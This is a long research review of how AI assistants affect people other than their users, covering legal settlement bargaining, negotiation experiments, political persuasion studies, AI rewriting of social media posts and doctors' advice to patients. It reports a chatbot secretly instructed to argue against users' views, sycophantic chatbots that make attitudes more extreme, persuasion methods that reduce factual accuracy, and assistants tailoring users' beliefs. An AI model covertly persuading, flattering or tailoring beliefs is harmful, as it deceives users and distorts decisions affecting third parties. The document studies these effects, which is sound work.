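Economists have long suggested that disputes reach court because both sides are too optimistic. *Does Overconfidence Lead to Bargaining Failures?* cites work on this idea from as early as 1984. A simple example of the author's own shows how one person's optimism affects the other.

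Suppose a claim for $100,000 has a 50% chance of succeeding, and a trial would cost each side $10,000. A claimant with accurate beliefs expects to net $40,000 from a trial, so she will accept any offer above that. A defendant with accurate beliefs expects a trial to cost him $60,000 in total, so he will pay any amount below that. If they settle at the midpoint, he pays her $50,000.

Now suppose the claimant's assistant convinces her that she has a 65% chance. She will no longer accept less than $55,000, and the midpoint rises to $57,500. She gains $7,500 from her mistake, and the defendant loses the same amount. But if his assistant also convinces him that her chance is only 35%, he will pay no more than $45,000. They can't agree, so they go to trial and waste $20,000 between them.

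| | Accurate defendant | Overconfident defendant |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate claimant | She gets $50,000, he pays $50,000 | She gets $42,500, he pays $42,500 |
| Overconfident claimant | She gets $57,500, he pays $57,500 | She gets $40,000, he pays $60,000 |

(The figures for the trial are averages after costs.)

A claimant who faces an overconfident defendant gets $42,500 if her own beliefs are accurate and only $40,000 if she is overconfident too. This makes it a game of chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other and each wants the other to swerve, but both crash if neither does. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side would do better by being overconfident whatever the other side believed.

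An assistant that chose beliefs purely for the claimant's benefit would therefore have to guess how confident the defendant was. With these numbers, being overconfident earns a person more on average as long as fewer than three in four opponents are overconfident. If three-quarters of people on each side were overconfident, 56% of cases would go to trial, and each pair would lose an average of $11,250.

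An assistant that corrected its user's overconfidence would mostly benefit the other side. If both people are overconfident and the claimant's assistant corrects her, she gains $2,500 and the defendant gains $17,500. An assistant that considered only her interests would still have a weak reason to correct her, but she would gain much more if the defendant's assistant corrected him instead.

Small errors can be harmless, because bargaining breaks down only if the two sides' errors add up to more than 20 percentage points. If each side were nine points too optimistic, they would still settle at $50,000. If the defendant is 15 points too optimistic, the claimant does best by being slightly too optimistic herself, by just under five points, which gets her almost $45,000. An assistant would have to know both sides' beliefs very precisely to exploit this, because a small misjudgment would send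 the case to trial.

The example assumes that people split whatever bargaining range their beliefs leave them and learn nothing from each other's offers. A real defendant might take the claimant's firmness as a sign that she has good evidence, or might simply refuse to pay more. The experiments also suggest that people are often overconfident before they consult anyone. An assistant that only agreed with such people would do little to prevent a trial, while one that pointed out weaknesses in their case might.

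### Preparing one side with an AI mediator

In *Automated Mediator for Human Negotiation*, Bergen and Kraus (2026) studied AI that helps someone prepare for a negotiation. They asked 38 students to imagine a dispute with two flatmates over chores, quiet hours and guests. Twenty prepared by talking for eight to ten minutes to a system built on GPT-4o, and 18 talked to a professional mediator. The system had no information about what the flatmates wanted, just as a real assistant often has only its user's account.

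Affirming content appeared in 36.6% of the AI's messages and 18.9% of the human mediators'. The students rated the importance of each issue on a five-point scale before and after the conversation. The average rating rose by 0.20 among students who talked to the AI and fell by 0.36 among those who talked to a human mediator. Bergen and Kraus interpret the rise as a sign that the students were becoming entrenched.

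This evidence is suggestive but far from conclusive, because the groups were small and the AI differed from the human mediators in many ways besides how often it affirmed people. A student might also rate an issue as more important just because she has thought about it. Still, flatmates can often reach a good deal if each gives way on what matters least to them, which is harder if every issue has come to seem more important.

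The AI inferred what the students wanted with about a third less error than the human mediators. But neither kind of preparation significantly improved the students' readiness to understand their flatmates. Tailoring may therefore not help the people a user has to deal with, even when it is based on a very accurate picture of what the user wants.

Bergen and Kraus then redesigned the system to affirm users less, challenge vague answers, and ask questions such as what would happen if a flatmate saw things completely differently, how realistic the user's hopes were, and whether she had a backup plan. A second AI component, which checked every message before the user saw it, applied stricter rules and rejected 22.2% of messages, up from 2.6%.

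With another 22 students, the share of affirming messages fell to 16.8%, slightly below the human mediators' rate. The students still became significantly more confident about negotiating. Their trust in the mediator rose less than with the first version, and the increase was no longer statistically significant. So developers can make a system less affirming with fairly simple instructions, but users may trust it less.

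Bergen and Kraus tried the redesign to stop the issues from seeming more important, but they don't report whether it did. None of the students went on to negotiate, and the flatmates were imaginary, so the experiment can't show whether less affirmation leads to fairer or more frequent agreements.

### Better offers are not the same as changed beliefs

An assistant can also affect a counterpart by suggesting a better deal, whatever its user believes. In *Choose Your Agent*, Zhu, Thain and colleagues (2026) had 243 people trade coloured chips in groups of three. Each colour was worth a different amount to each player, so a trade could make both traders richer. Everyone played three games, each with a different kind of AI help. An adviser recommended moves, a coach commented on moves players drafted, and a delegate moved for them. All three used the same model, and players could decline the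 help on any turn.

Zhu and colleagues measured each group's gains as a share of the most it could have gained, and compared them with those of 72 groups from an earlier study, which had played without AI and averaged 0.537. Access to the delegate raised this by 0.084, to the coach by 0.026 and to the adviser by 0.006. The coach's and adviser's effects are far from statistically significant. The delegate's effect is significant before correction for testing three kinds of help (p = 0.033) but not after it (p = 0.10).

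Zhu and colleagues also report that delegates helped players who didn't use them. In games where a delegate was available, players who never used it to make an offer gained 21.6% more than players in the earlier study (average scores of 0.218 and 0.179). This would be a substantial benefit to third parties if the delegates caused it, but the difference is not quite significant even before correction (p = 0.054). Players also chose whether to use the delegate, and good bargainers may have preferred to play without it.

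The adviser games are another reason for doubt. They had about as many accepted AI-assisted trades as the delegate games, and the trades were nearly as good, yet players who ignored the adviser did no better than players in the earlier study. Zhu and colleagues themselves conclude that self-selection explains at least part of the 21.6%.

The evidence that AI improved the offers themselves is stronger. In the adviser games, accepted trades that began with an AI-assisted offer created 3.20 units of value for the two traders, compared with 2.68 for offers that players made alone. Much of the advice had no effect, though. Players who asked the adviser for an offer submitted it unchanged about 71% of the time, but only about 30% changed an offer after hearing from the coach. When the coach commented on whether to accept another player's offer, players kept their first decision 96% of the time.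 They had only 60 seconds to make an offer, and the AI took about ten seconds of that to respond, which may have discouraged them from reconsidering.

None of this shows what happens when an assistant changes people's beliefs. Zhu and colleagues didn't measure beliefs about fairness or about the other players, and each player knew exactly what her own chips were worth. A claimant in a lawsuit has to estimate the value of her case, which leaves much more room for wishful thinking. The two sides in a lawsuit also have less to gain from a clever proposal. In the settlement example, they can save at most $20,000 by agreeing, and beyond that every extra dollar for one comes from the other. Still, an assistant that suggested payment in instalments, for example, might help both the firm owner and her supplier, even while it made her too confident about winning.

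People may eventually leave bargaining entirely to AI. In *Advancing AI Negotiations*, Vaccaro and colleagues (2025) ran about 120,000 negotiations between AI agents that followed instructions written by 253 people. Agents whose instructions emphasised warmth reached more deals but claimed less in each one, while dominant agents claimed more when they did reach a deal. The warm agents faced a trade-off similar to that of the less demanding claimant in the settlement example, who avoids a trial but accepts less. No human's beliefs changed in these negotiations, but people's beliefs may affect the instructions they give their agents. Someone who is certain that she is right, for example, may tell her agent not to compromise.

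### How people treat bargainers they take for AI

Counterparts may also respond to the AI itself. *The cost of being seen as AI in group bargaining* (Godazgar, Mutzner and Yasseri, 2026) reported an experiment with 2,234 people in which groups of three divided 12 points over ten rounds. Any two players could agree on a split and leave the third with nothing. Each player saw the other two labelled as human or AI, but all the players were people, and none knew how they were labelled to the others.

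In mixed groups, players labelled as AI earned an average of £0.73 per round, about 18% less than the £0.88 earned by players labelled as human. They were slightly more likely to be left out of a deal (16.5% of the time, compared with 11.8%). But about 71% of the gap arose because they got less when they were included, and they earned less even in deals that all three players accepted.

The difference began with the first offer, when players labelled as human who faced one opponent of each kind offered the supposed human 3.33 points on average and the supposed AI 2.39. The gap in earnings did not clearly shrink over the ten rounds.

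Telling people that an AI player might be acting for a person did not eliminate the penalty against it. Godazgar and colleagues told some groups that the AI players were independent agents, and others that people might have delegated their decisions to AI. The penalty was £0.16 per round in the first case and £0.15 in the second, though the researchers couldn't rule out that the second description reduced it slightly.

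Someone who sends an AI to bargain for her may therefore get a worse deal just because the other side knows about it. This penalty would reduce any advantage she gained at the counterpart's expense. It would also give her a reason to hide the AI, and if she hid it, the counterpart would have less chance to allow for its influence. The players in Zhu and colleagues' experiment couldn't tell who was using AI, so this penalty could not have affected the results.

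The experiment is less informative about people who take AI advice in private. If a firm owner asks an assistant about her contract and then phones the supplier herself, the supplier sees no AI label. He might react quite differently to a person AI had advised than to one AI represented, and Godazgar and colleagues tested only the second. Their results do suggest a risk for people who use no AI at all. Every player who lost money because of the AI label was a person making her own decisions, and a supplier could similarly mistake a customer's own careful letter for a chatbot's work.

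### When both sides have an assistant

None of these experiments gave each side of a dispute its own assistant before they bargained. In Zhu and colleagues' experiment, all three players had access to AI, but only during the game, and they had no disputed facts to interpret. Bergen and Kraus used their system to prepare one real person to face two imaginary ones, and they plan to use it with every party to a dispute.

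The motorcycle case would suit such an experiment. Researchers could give an assistant to neither side, to one side or to both, and record each person's predictions and sense of fairness before the bargaining starts. If the settlement example is right, an assistant that makes one person overconfident should usually move the settlement in that person's favour, but more negotiations should fail when both sides have one. The researchers could also test an assistant that asks its user to name the weaknesses in their own case. If it helped when only one side had it, they could measure how much of the benefit went to the opponent.

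The outcome would depend largely on what each assistant could read. In Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment, an ordinary chatbot brought people's choices closer together, probably because it could reason about the task independently. Two assistants that had both read the full case file might do the same for a claimant and a defendant. But the firm owner's assistant and the supplier's assistant each normally have only the information their user gives them. Even if neither flattered its user, each could conclude that its user was likely to win.

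## Experiments on voters and on how changed opinions spread

When a citizen votes on a tax after talking to her assistant, most of the people who live with the result will never meet her, so they can't argue with her as a supplier could. As in Caplan's account of voting, almost all the harm from a mistaken vote falls on them.

One mistaken vote almost never changes a result, but mistakes that mostly favour one side can. Suppose 100,000 voters in a referendum on a tax choose the side they would have rejected if they had understood the question. If each is equally likely to err in either direction, the tax will typically get about 300 votes too many or too few. If 55% of them err in favour of the tax, it will get 10,000 votes too many (the author's calculations). An assistant that gives millions of people the same slant can create such an imbalance, and one that corrects a common misconception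 can remove it.

### Eight weeks of hints against one open argument

The best estimate of what a slanted assistant does in everyday use comes from an experiment with registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, built a chatbot service resembling ChatGPT and gave people four weeks to get used to it. They then randomly divided 3,160 of these users into three groups. For eight weeks, one group's chatbot was secretly instructed to argue against the user's view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject could come up naturally. The other two groups used an ordinary chatbot, and at the end one of them also had a single conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their view.

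The researchers treated a question about paying everyone $1,500 a month as a hypothetical ballot. The hidden arguments moved the vote 1 percentage point in the intended direction (95% confidence interval −1.6 to 3.7), while the single open conversation moved it 21 points. On a more sensitive three-question scale, the effect was 0.034 standard deviations for the hidden arguments, just significant on a one-sided test, and 0.36 for the open conversation.

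The chatbot had few opportunities to carry out its hidden campaign. The researchers paid participants to have at least ten conversations a week and chose basic income as the topic because it relates to everyday worries about jobs and money, but the chatbot raised it in only about 3.4% of conversations. After five weeks, two-thirds of the group had not encountered the campaign. The researchers then added an economics story to everyone's daily news digest and suggested economic topics on the home page, which increased the share who had encountered it to 60%. Other topics would have given the chatbot even fewer openings, since immigration came up in 0.3% of conversations and abortion in 0.04%.

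The rarity of the arguments only partly explains their small effect. Velez and colleagues estimate that the arguments moved the people who received them by 0.068 standard deviations, only about a fifth of the effect of the open conversation. People whose habits gave the chatbot more openings heard over twice as many arguments as those who gave it the fewest, but were no more persuaded. The hints were also short, with a median of 54 words naming basic income per conversation, compared with 212 in the open chat.

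Timing probably also explains some of the gap. The researchers measured the effect of the open conversation as soon as it ended, but by then many of the hints were days or weeks old. Among people who'd had an opening for a hint in the previous 24 hours, the hidden arguments had an effect of about 0.10. These people selected themselves into the group, so the figure is only suggestive, but the tenfold difference may overstate how much more an open argument matters by polling day.

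Users of the slanted chatbot were somewhat more likely to say it was trying to persuade them, and less willing to recommend it or keep using it, though they sent about as many messages as other users. A company that tried harder to persuade users would presumably lose more goodwill.

A one-point shift in vote share would change the margin by two points, which is enough to decide a close election. In the experiment, however, supporters and opponents of basic income heard opposite arguments, so the shifts partly offset each other, whereas a company trying to win a referendum would push everyone the same way.

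An assistant that served its user would have no reason to bring up basic income in a chat about holiday plans. But it would also have few political conversations, which limits how much it can harm or help other voters. That limit doesn't apply when the citizen asks about the tax herself. Her conversation would then be more like the open one, except that an assistant trying to please her would probably not argue against her.

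### How far open persuasion goes

AI models that openly try to persuade people do so effectively in experiments. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 UK adults each discuss one of 707 political issues with one of 19 models. Participants rated their agreement with a policy out of 100 before and after the conversation. Models told only to be as persuasive as possible moved opinion by 8.3 points, and models told to supply facts and evidence moved it by 10.6. Between 36% and 42% of the original effect remained a month after people talked to GPT-4o.

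Hause Lin and colleagues ran similar experiments on real elections. PsyPost's *AI can change political opinions by flooding voters* reports that a six-minute chat moved support for a US presidential candidate by nearly four points out of 100. According to Brewminate, Trump supporters moved almost four points towards Harris, Harris supporters moved a little over two towards Trump, and voters in Canada and Poland moved by about ten on average. Participants in both projects knew that they were talking to AI. In AIhub's *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters in either direction* (2026), David Rand, who worked on both projects, cautions that chatbots can persuade only people who engage with them, which the experiment on basic income has since confirmed.

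Newer models are more persuasive than both campaign advertisements and human persuaders. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) compared seven models with standard campaign advertisements in experiments with 19,145 people and found that the models were more persuasive. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with human persuaders, including elite debaters who had chosen the issues, spent about eight hours on paid research and could earn bonuses of up to £1,000. None of the 275 human persuaders was clearly more persuasive than the AI.

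The table shows the main results on a common scale from 0 to 100. The author converted the first two rows from shifts on a five-point scale.

| Conversation | Average movement | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden arguments over eight weeks | about 1 | Velez and colleagues |
| One open argument on the same subject | about 12 | Velez and colleagues |
| AI told to supply facts, UK issues | 10.6 | Hackenburg and colleagues, 2025 |
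| AI in the contest with humans | about 13 | Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026 |
| Elite debaters in that contest | 8.3 | Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026 |
| Ordinary people in that contest | 4.7 | Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026 |
| Chat about a US presidential candidate | 2 to 4 | Lin and colleagues |

In all these experiments, the experimenters chose in advance the conclusion the assistant would argue for. However, one technique in the 2025 experiments is technically close to belief tailoring. The researchers trained a model to predict how much each possible reply would change the listener's belief. At every turn, the system generated at least a dozen replies and sent the one with the highest prediction. This made open-source models 2.3 points more persuasive. A developer could in principle use the same method to choose replies by a different measure, such as how much better they would make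 the user feel.

Two findings would matter to such a developer. Using information about the listener to tailor the models' arguments added only 0.43 points on average, though tailoring might do more for comfort, which depends on what a particular person is afraid of. The prompts and training methods that made models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate. If the same is true of the developer's system, choosing replies for their effect on beliefs would leave users with more false beliefs, even if nobody asked the system to lie.

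A citizen affects other people through her actions, not her answers on an agreement scale. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026), conversations with AI raised the share of people who signed a real petition by over 10 percentage points. But the models and strategies that changed attitudes most did not reliably produce the most signatures, so attitude shifts are a poor guide to the size of the effect on votes.

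A model may also influence public decisions without persuading people through argument. PsyPost's *Just a few chats with a biased AI* describes research in which people played a mayor dividing a city's budget between public safety, education, veterans' services and welfare. They made a first allocation, discussed it with a chatbot and then made a final one. The study's lead author, Jillian Fisher, said that after a few interactions people of either party were more likely to mirror a biased model's leaning. If a real mayor did this, the model's bias would affect the whole city.

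### What agreement does to political views

Most of these chatbots argued against their users. In *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (2025), Steve Rathje, Meryl Ye and colleagues studied 3,285 people across three experiments on chatbots that agree with their users. In the first, 1,083 Americans talked briefly to GPT-4o, according to Hedrih's *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are "better than average"* (2026). The researchers instructed the chatbot to validate some people's views on gun control and to question others'. A third group discussed gun control with GPT-4o without special instructions, and a control group talked to it about owning cats and dogs.

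Iyer (2025) reports in *What Research Says About 'AI Sycophancy'* that a validating chatbot made attitudes 2.68 points more extreme and people 4.04 points more certain. A questioning chatbot made attitudes 2.28 points less extreme than in the control group. This experiment had a control group, so it avoids the main problem with the *Science* study of personal quarrels and shows that affirmation can change people's attitudes from what they would otherwise have been.

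GPT-4o without special instructions did not significantly increase the extremity of people's views, although the researchers had predicted it would. Similarly, Conlon and Schwardmann found that an ordinary chatbot did not make people's choices about money diverge. So a chatbot that tries to agree with users can entrench their political views, but these results don't show that ordinary chatbots do.

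The third experiment separated the effects of warmth and content. Some validating chatbots supplied facts that supported the user, while others only expressed approval. The questioning chatbots also came in versions with and without facts. The validating chatbot left people with more extreme views than the questioning one only when both supplied facts. Selective emphasis therefore made people's views more extreme, while validation mainly made the conversation more enjoyable. Users would have had difficulty noticing the selective emphasis, because they regarded the validating chatbots as unbiased and the questioning ones as highly biased.

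*AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes* reports a conflicting result. Its participants talked about housing, immigration or economic policy with an AI instructed to either strengthen or weaken their views. The conversations reduced people's confidence in their beliefs for up to 21 days, but there was no evidence that they strengthened attitudes. In both projects, chatbots that challenged people made them less sure of their views. It is still disputed whether agreeable chatbots make people surer, and an effect of two or three points would be easy to miss.

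Even if an AI assistant's agreement entrenches people's views, it may not change many election results. Someone who comes to support or oppose gun control more strongly still votes the same way. Greater certainty would affect other people if it made citizens more likely to vote, or less willing to accept a compromise or a defeat, but we can't learn from attitude ratings whether it does.

### A bot that knew the right answers

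Tailoring can also make voters better informed, which benefits everyone who lives under the laws they vote for. Proma, Pate and colleagues (2025), in *Personalized Large Language Models Can Increase the Belief Accuracy of Social Networks*, tested this with 1,265 people around the 2024 US presidential election. Between 10 and 28 people took part in each online session. They read a statement about overpopulation, immigration, fuel or inflation, rated how much they believed it on a five-point scale, and gave their reasons. They then saw three other responses, could change their rating, and chose three of six participants to follow. Each session covered three statements this way, two of them false.

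All three responses came from other people in the control sessions, while a personal bot supplied one of them in the rest. The researchers told the bot, which ran on GPT-4o-mini, whether the statement was true. It found supporting material among more than 70,000 news articles, then adapted its choice of sources and its style to the person's tastes, as predicted by another program. This is the most benign kind of personalisation, in which the user's tastes affect the presentation but not the conclusion.

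People with a bot moved 0.35 points towards the truth on average, compared with 0.10 for people who saw only their peers. The difference is about half a standard deviation (the author's calculation), a large effect for one short message. The difference held for true and false statements, before and after the election, and across demographic groups.

The experiment is good evidence that such a bot could benefit people other than its user, but the bot had been told the answer in advance, and a real assistant often isn't. The experiment also didn't include a bot without personalisation, so it doesn't show that fitting the message to the reader helped. Personalisation added little in the persuasion experiments, which suggests that most of the gain here came from the facts.

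Proma and colleagues also conclude that the bot changed whom people followed. About 70% of those who had a bot followed it at least once, and over half of these followed it in all three rounds. The paper also claims that people who had a bot chose more accurate humans to follow. On a scale where 0 is the most accurate answer and 4 the least, the humans they followed scored 1.55 on average, compared with 2.02 in the control group.

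The researchers' scoring method probably exaggerates the gap. To make the groups comparable, they left out the most accurate participant each person followed. This left two ordinary humans for someone who had followed the bot, but the two worst of three humans for someone in the control group. If answers were spread evenly over the five options, dropping the best of three would raise the average of the other two from 2.0 to 2.6, even if nobody had chosen more carefully (the author's calculation). Everybody in the bot sessions had a bot, so the other people available to follow may also have become more accurate.

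For the same reason, the experiment can't show whether accuracy spread to people without a bot. To find out, researchers would need to run sessions where only some participants had one and check whether the others became more accurate.

### When AI rewrites what the neighbours read

An assistant can affect other people's opinions before it changes its user's. Suppose someone writes a post about gun control and asks an AI to improve it. If the AI's version favours gun control slightly more than hers did, her friends respond to a view she doesn't quite hold. *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* (Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues, 2026) models what happens when many people do this.

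Each person's opinion is a number from 0 (against) to 1 (in favour). Person i starts with opinion xᵢ(0), and at each step her opinion becomes

xᵢ(t+1) = λ · xᵢ(0) + (1 − λ) · Σⱼ Wᵢⱼ · f(xⱼ(t))

Here λ is how stubbornly she sticks to her original view, and Wᵢⱼ is how much weight she gives to person j. (The full model lets λ differ between people.) The function f is what the AI does to an opinion on its way to the reader. Without AI, f(x) is just x, and the equation becomes a standard model of social influence that researchers have checked against experiments with people. In the simplest case with AI,

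f(x) = m · x + (1 − m) · ν

so every edit pulls the opinion a little towards a fixed point ν, and the pull is stronger when m is smaller. It is as if everyone had one extra friend who always held opinion ν and never listened to anybody.

In an example made up for this report, two friends hear only from each other. One starts at 0.2 and the other at 0.6, so their average is 0.4. If m is 0.9 and ν is 0.8, a single edit raises the average opinion by 0.04. With λ at 0.3, the average real opinion rises from 0.400 to 0.428 after one exchange and 0.446 after two, and settles at 0.476. It keeps rising after the first exchange because each friend has moved towards the other's edited words, and the AI then edits what they write next.

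| Stubbornness (λ) | Shift from a single edit | Final average without AI | Final average with AI | Final shift as a multiple of one edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.04 | 0.40 | 0.425 | 0.6 |
| 0.3 | 0.04 | 0.40 | 0.476 | 1.9 |
| 0.1 | 0.04 | 0.40 | 0.589 | 4.7 |

In the last row, a pair who were on balance against the policy end up on balance in favour of it. Tsirtsis and colleagues prove that when everybody is equally stubborn and the weights are balanced, as they are between friends who influence each other equally, the multiple is

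(1 − λ) / [λ + (1 − λ)(1 − m)]

This is above one whenever m(1 − λ) > λ. So a network can shrink or enlarge an AI's bias, depending on how firmly people hold their original views.

To find out whether real models have such a bias, the researchers asked nine of them to write or improve social media posts on 13 contested topics while preserving the meaning. Classifiers then scored the opinions in the original and edited versions. The model they examined most closely, Google's gemma-3-12b-it, made posts more favourable to every topic except atheism, where it made them less favourable. Models from different companies mostly leaned the same way, so a user can't count on other people's assistants to balance her own. The opinions a model gave when asked predicted its edits only moderately well. On atheism, the models gave favourable opinions but still made people's posts less favourable.

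Tsirtsis and colleagues then simulated a network of about 80,000 real Twitter accounts in which some users let the model edit every post. When 60% of users did this, the final shift in average opinion on abortion was up to 8.9 times the average change from a single edit, across the populations they tried. The multiple can be large even when the shift is small, because in the formula it is highest when the AI's pull is weakest. With m at 0.99 and λ at 0.1, the multiple is about 8.3, but the two friends' average opinion rises by only 0.03.

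The researchers measured the editing bias but simulated its spread through the network. Real users can reject an edit or change it back, and readers may discount a post that sounds like a chatbot. LinkedIn has since dropped its feature for improving users' posts, which it had offered for more than two years.

Platforms can also steer this kind of bias, intentionally or not. The same researchers tested a feature on X that uses the chatbot Grok to explain posts. Following X's published instructions, they had Grok explain 39 posts in favour of abortion rights and 39 against. In the explanations of posts in favour, 35% of Grok's statements supported the post and 10% opposed it. In the explanations of posts against, most statements supported the post and 4% opposed it. The imbalance largely disappeared when the researchers removed the instruction to provide "truthful and based insights" and challenge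 mainstream narratives. People who use the feature to understand a post therefore get a slant that neither they nor the poster chose.

### Groups that mix people and AI

Experiments with human groups have had less gloomy results than the simulations, though most are small. In *An Experimental Method to Study Opinion Diffusion in Human-AI Hybrid Societies*, Gaubert, Devaux and colleagues (2026) arranged 25 positions in a grid. Statements about whether red meat causes cancer and heart disease passed between neighbouring positions for eight rounds. At each position, a participant picked the neighbouring statement that the group would most likely agree with and rewrote it. Polarisation, measured as the variance of opinions scored −1, 0 or 1, ended at 0.45 when all participants were human and 0.20 when half were Grok.

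The researchers ran each of these two versions only once, so the difference could be due to chance, and they call the results preliminary. Participants were also trying to represent the group's opinion rather than their own. The mixed group became less polarised partly because statements denying the link disappeared. Losing those statements is good if they were wrong, but a group's polarisation score can also fall because it lost a minority view that was right.

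*AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups* (2026) is further from politics. In its experiment, 127 students tried to agree on descriptions with partners, some of which were AI agents. One of the eight conditions had only six people.

A larger experiment suggests that the effect on other people depends on whose views the assistant takes into account. In *AI-Mediated Communication Can Reduce Opinion-Based Network Segregation*, Huq, Claggett and Shirado (2025) had 711 Americans discuss a controversial topic in small chat rooms and let them move between rooms over four rounds. Some received suggested messages that expressed their own position, while others received suggestions that also took into account the views of the people in the room. Segregation by opinion stayed about the same when the suggestions reflected only the participant's own position, but fell significantly when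 they also considered other people's views, apparently because the conversations became more positive and people were more willing to stay with those who disagreed.

Many participants used few or none of the assistant's suggestions, so even people who barely used it benefited. Simply telling participants to communicate in the same considerate way had no detectable effect on segregation. The sessions involved strangers and lasted about half an hour, so it is unclear whether people would keep accepting such help in arguments they badly wanted to win.

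### Whether persuaded people persuade others

Someone who changes her mind after talking to an assistant may then change her friends' minds. No experiment seems to have tested this directly, by randomly giving one person an assistant and then measuring the opinions of someone she talks to.

The closest study is *Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots* (Song, Yang and colleagues, 2026). In it, 83 people prepared for an online discussion of a social issue by talking to a chatbot that opposed their view, reinforced it or stayed balanced. Each then discussed the issue with another person. Those who had talked to the opposing chatbot changed their opinions more, while those who had talked to the reinforcing one used more agreeable language with their human partner. Critics of sycophancy might have expected people whose views had just been reinforced to be harder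 to talk to, but a small experiment on one conversation is weak evidence either way. We also can't tell from agreeable language whether the partner's view changed.

*Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* (2026) also examines discussions that people prepared for with AI. In groups whose members first reflected privately with an AI, the distance between the most extreme members narrowed by 0.56 points during the discussion, compared with 0.45 in groups that did a static version of the exercise and 0.37 in groups that did neither. Individuals changed their opinions by about the same amount overall in all three cases, so the preparation may have helped people reach agreement without making them more persuadable.

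The contest between AI and human persuaders suggests that an AI's arguments may be less persuasive when people pass them on. Hackenburg and colleagues let 43 of the elite debaters study the AI that had beaten them. In two four-hour sessions, the debaters could talk to it, read its instructions and see what it would have said at any point in their own past conversations. Afterwards they used 54% more checkable facts per conversation, but their persuasive effect rose by only one point, which was not statistically significant. When the researchers limited the AI to short messages at human typing speed, it did no better than the coached debaters. Much of its advantage came from supplying a great deal of information very quickly, which people can't do in ordinary conversation.

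If people pass on an assistant's arguments, each listener's opinion will probably change less than the original user's did. In that contest, ordinary people with money at stake moved strangers by 4.7 points, compared with about 13 for the AI, and most citizens try much less hard to persuade others. But friends may be easier to persuade than strangers, and one user can talk to many of them. A user who moved five friends by three points each would change their opinions by 15 points in total, slightly more than the assistant had changed hers.

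## Evidence on patients and clinicians

Doctors have to deal with whatever a patient believes before they can treat him, whereas people can ignore a friend's opinion of a tax. Doctors also ask AI for advice themselves, and the beliefs they form affect their patients.

### A doctor who can't tell whether her patient has asked an AI

*Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (Liu and Sinchaisri, 2026) models an adviser whose client may also have asked a personal AI. The paper covers advisers in general, and applying it to medicine is this report's interpretation.

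A patient with a bad knee has to decide how many weeks of physiotherapy to do. His own first guess is μ₀. His doctor recommends S_A, and with probability p he also asks an assistant, which recommends S_P. He treats every recommendation as an honest estimate and takes a weighted average. If he hasn't asked the assistant, he settles on

D₀ = (μ₀ + r_A·S_A) / (1 + r_A)

and if he has, he settles on

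D₁ = (μ₀ + r_A·S_A + r_P·S_P) / (1 + r_A + r_P)

where r_A and r_P are his trust in the doctor and in the assistant, compared with his confidence in his own guess.

The doctor wants him to end up at r. She can predict the assistant's answer, since she could ask it the same question, but she doesn't know whether this patient has asked. Her best single recommendation, the one with the smallest expected squared error, is

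S_A* = r + (r − μ₀)/r_A + Δ·(r − S_P)

Δ = (1 + 1/r_A) · p·t / [(1 − p)(1 + t)² + p]

where t = r_P/(1 + r_A) measures the assistant's influence relative to that of the doctor and the patient's own guess combined. The middle term of S_A* corrects for the patient's guess, and the last term leans against the assistant. The error she can't remove is

L* = (r − S_P)² · p(1 − p)·t² / [(1 − p)(1 + t)² + p]

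Suppose the right answer and the patient's guess are both 10 weeks, the assistant says 5 weeks, and half of patients consult it. If r_A is 1 and r_P is 2, then t is 1, Δ is 0.4, and the doctor should recommend 12 weeks. Patients who asked the assistant end up at 8 weeks and the others at 11. Their squared errors are 4 and 1, so the expected squared error is 2.5.

If the doctor said 10 weeks, patients who hadn't asked the assistant would get the right answer and those who had would end up at 7.5, for an expected squared error of 3.125. By exaggerating, she brings the assistant's users half a week closer to the right answer, but she creates a belief externality for the other patients, who do a week of physiotherapy they don't need.

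Their position gets worse as more people use assistants (the author's calculations):

| Share of patients who ask the assistant | Doctor recommends | Those who didn't ask end at | Those who asked end at | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10.3 | 10.1 | 7.6 | 0.6 |
| 50% | 12.0 | 11.0 | 8.0 | 2.5 |
| 67% | 13.3 | 11.7 | 8.3 | 2.8 |
| 90% | 16.9 | 13.5 | 9.2 | 1.7 |
| 100% | 20.0 | – | 10.0 | 0 |

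The average error peaks when two-thirds of patients ask an AI assistant. As more patients ask, it falls because the doctor can aim her advice at the majority. The few who still rely on her alone end up with the largest errors.

She could avoid the problem by asking each patient whether he has consulted an assistant. In the model, she would then recommend 10 weeks to those who hadn't and 20 to those who had. But telling a patient 20 weeks while hoping he will do 10 is a form of belief tailoring, and it works only because patients in the model never suspect their doctor of exaggerating. A real doctor would do better to explain why 5 weeks is too few, which the model doesn't allow for. Liu and Sinchaisri do consider an adviser who faces a penalty for departing from a standard recommendation, and she stays closer to it as the penalty increases.

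Personalisation makes the doctor's task harder in two ways. Patients may believe that the assistant knows things about them that the doctor doesn't. If they attribute half of their uncertainty to such personal details, the smallest achievable error in the example rises from 2.5 to about 4.3, whether or not the assistant really knows anything useful. The doctor also can't easily predict an assistant that gives different patients different answers. If its answers still averaged 5 weeks but had a standard deviation of 2, the error would rise from 2.5 to 3.0. (Both figures are the author's, from the paper's formulas.)

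### How people combined the two kinds of advice

Liu and Sinchaisri also ran an experiment in which 69 people played a city manager and forecast things like the number of applications for a grant. They made a first forecast, saw advice labelled as coming from the city's AI system, a personal AI or a human expert, and then made a final forecast. When they saw advice from both AI systems, they put a weight of 0.35 on their first forecast, 0.37 on the city's system and 0.28 on the personal AI.

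These weights imply a t of 0.39 (95% confidence interval 0.22 to 0.60), compared with 1 in the physiotherapy example. If patients behaved the same way, the doctor would recommend about 11.3 weeks instead of 12, and the expected squared error would fall to about 0.6 (the author's calculation). The problem is therefore much smaller if people trust their assistants only this much.

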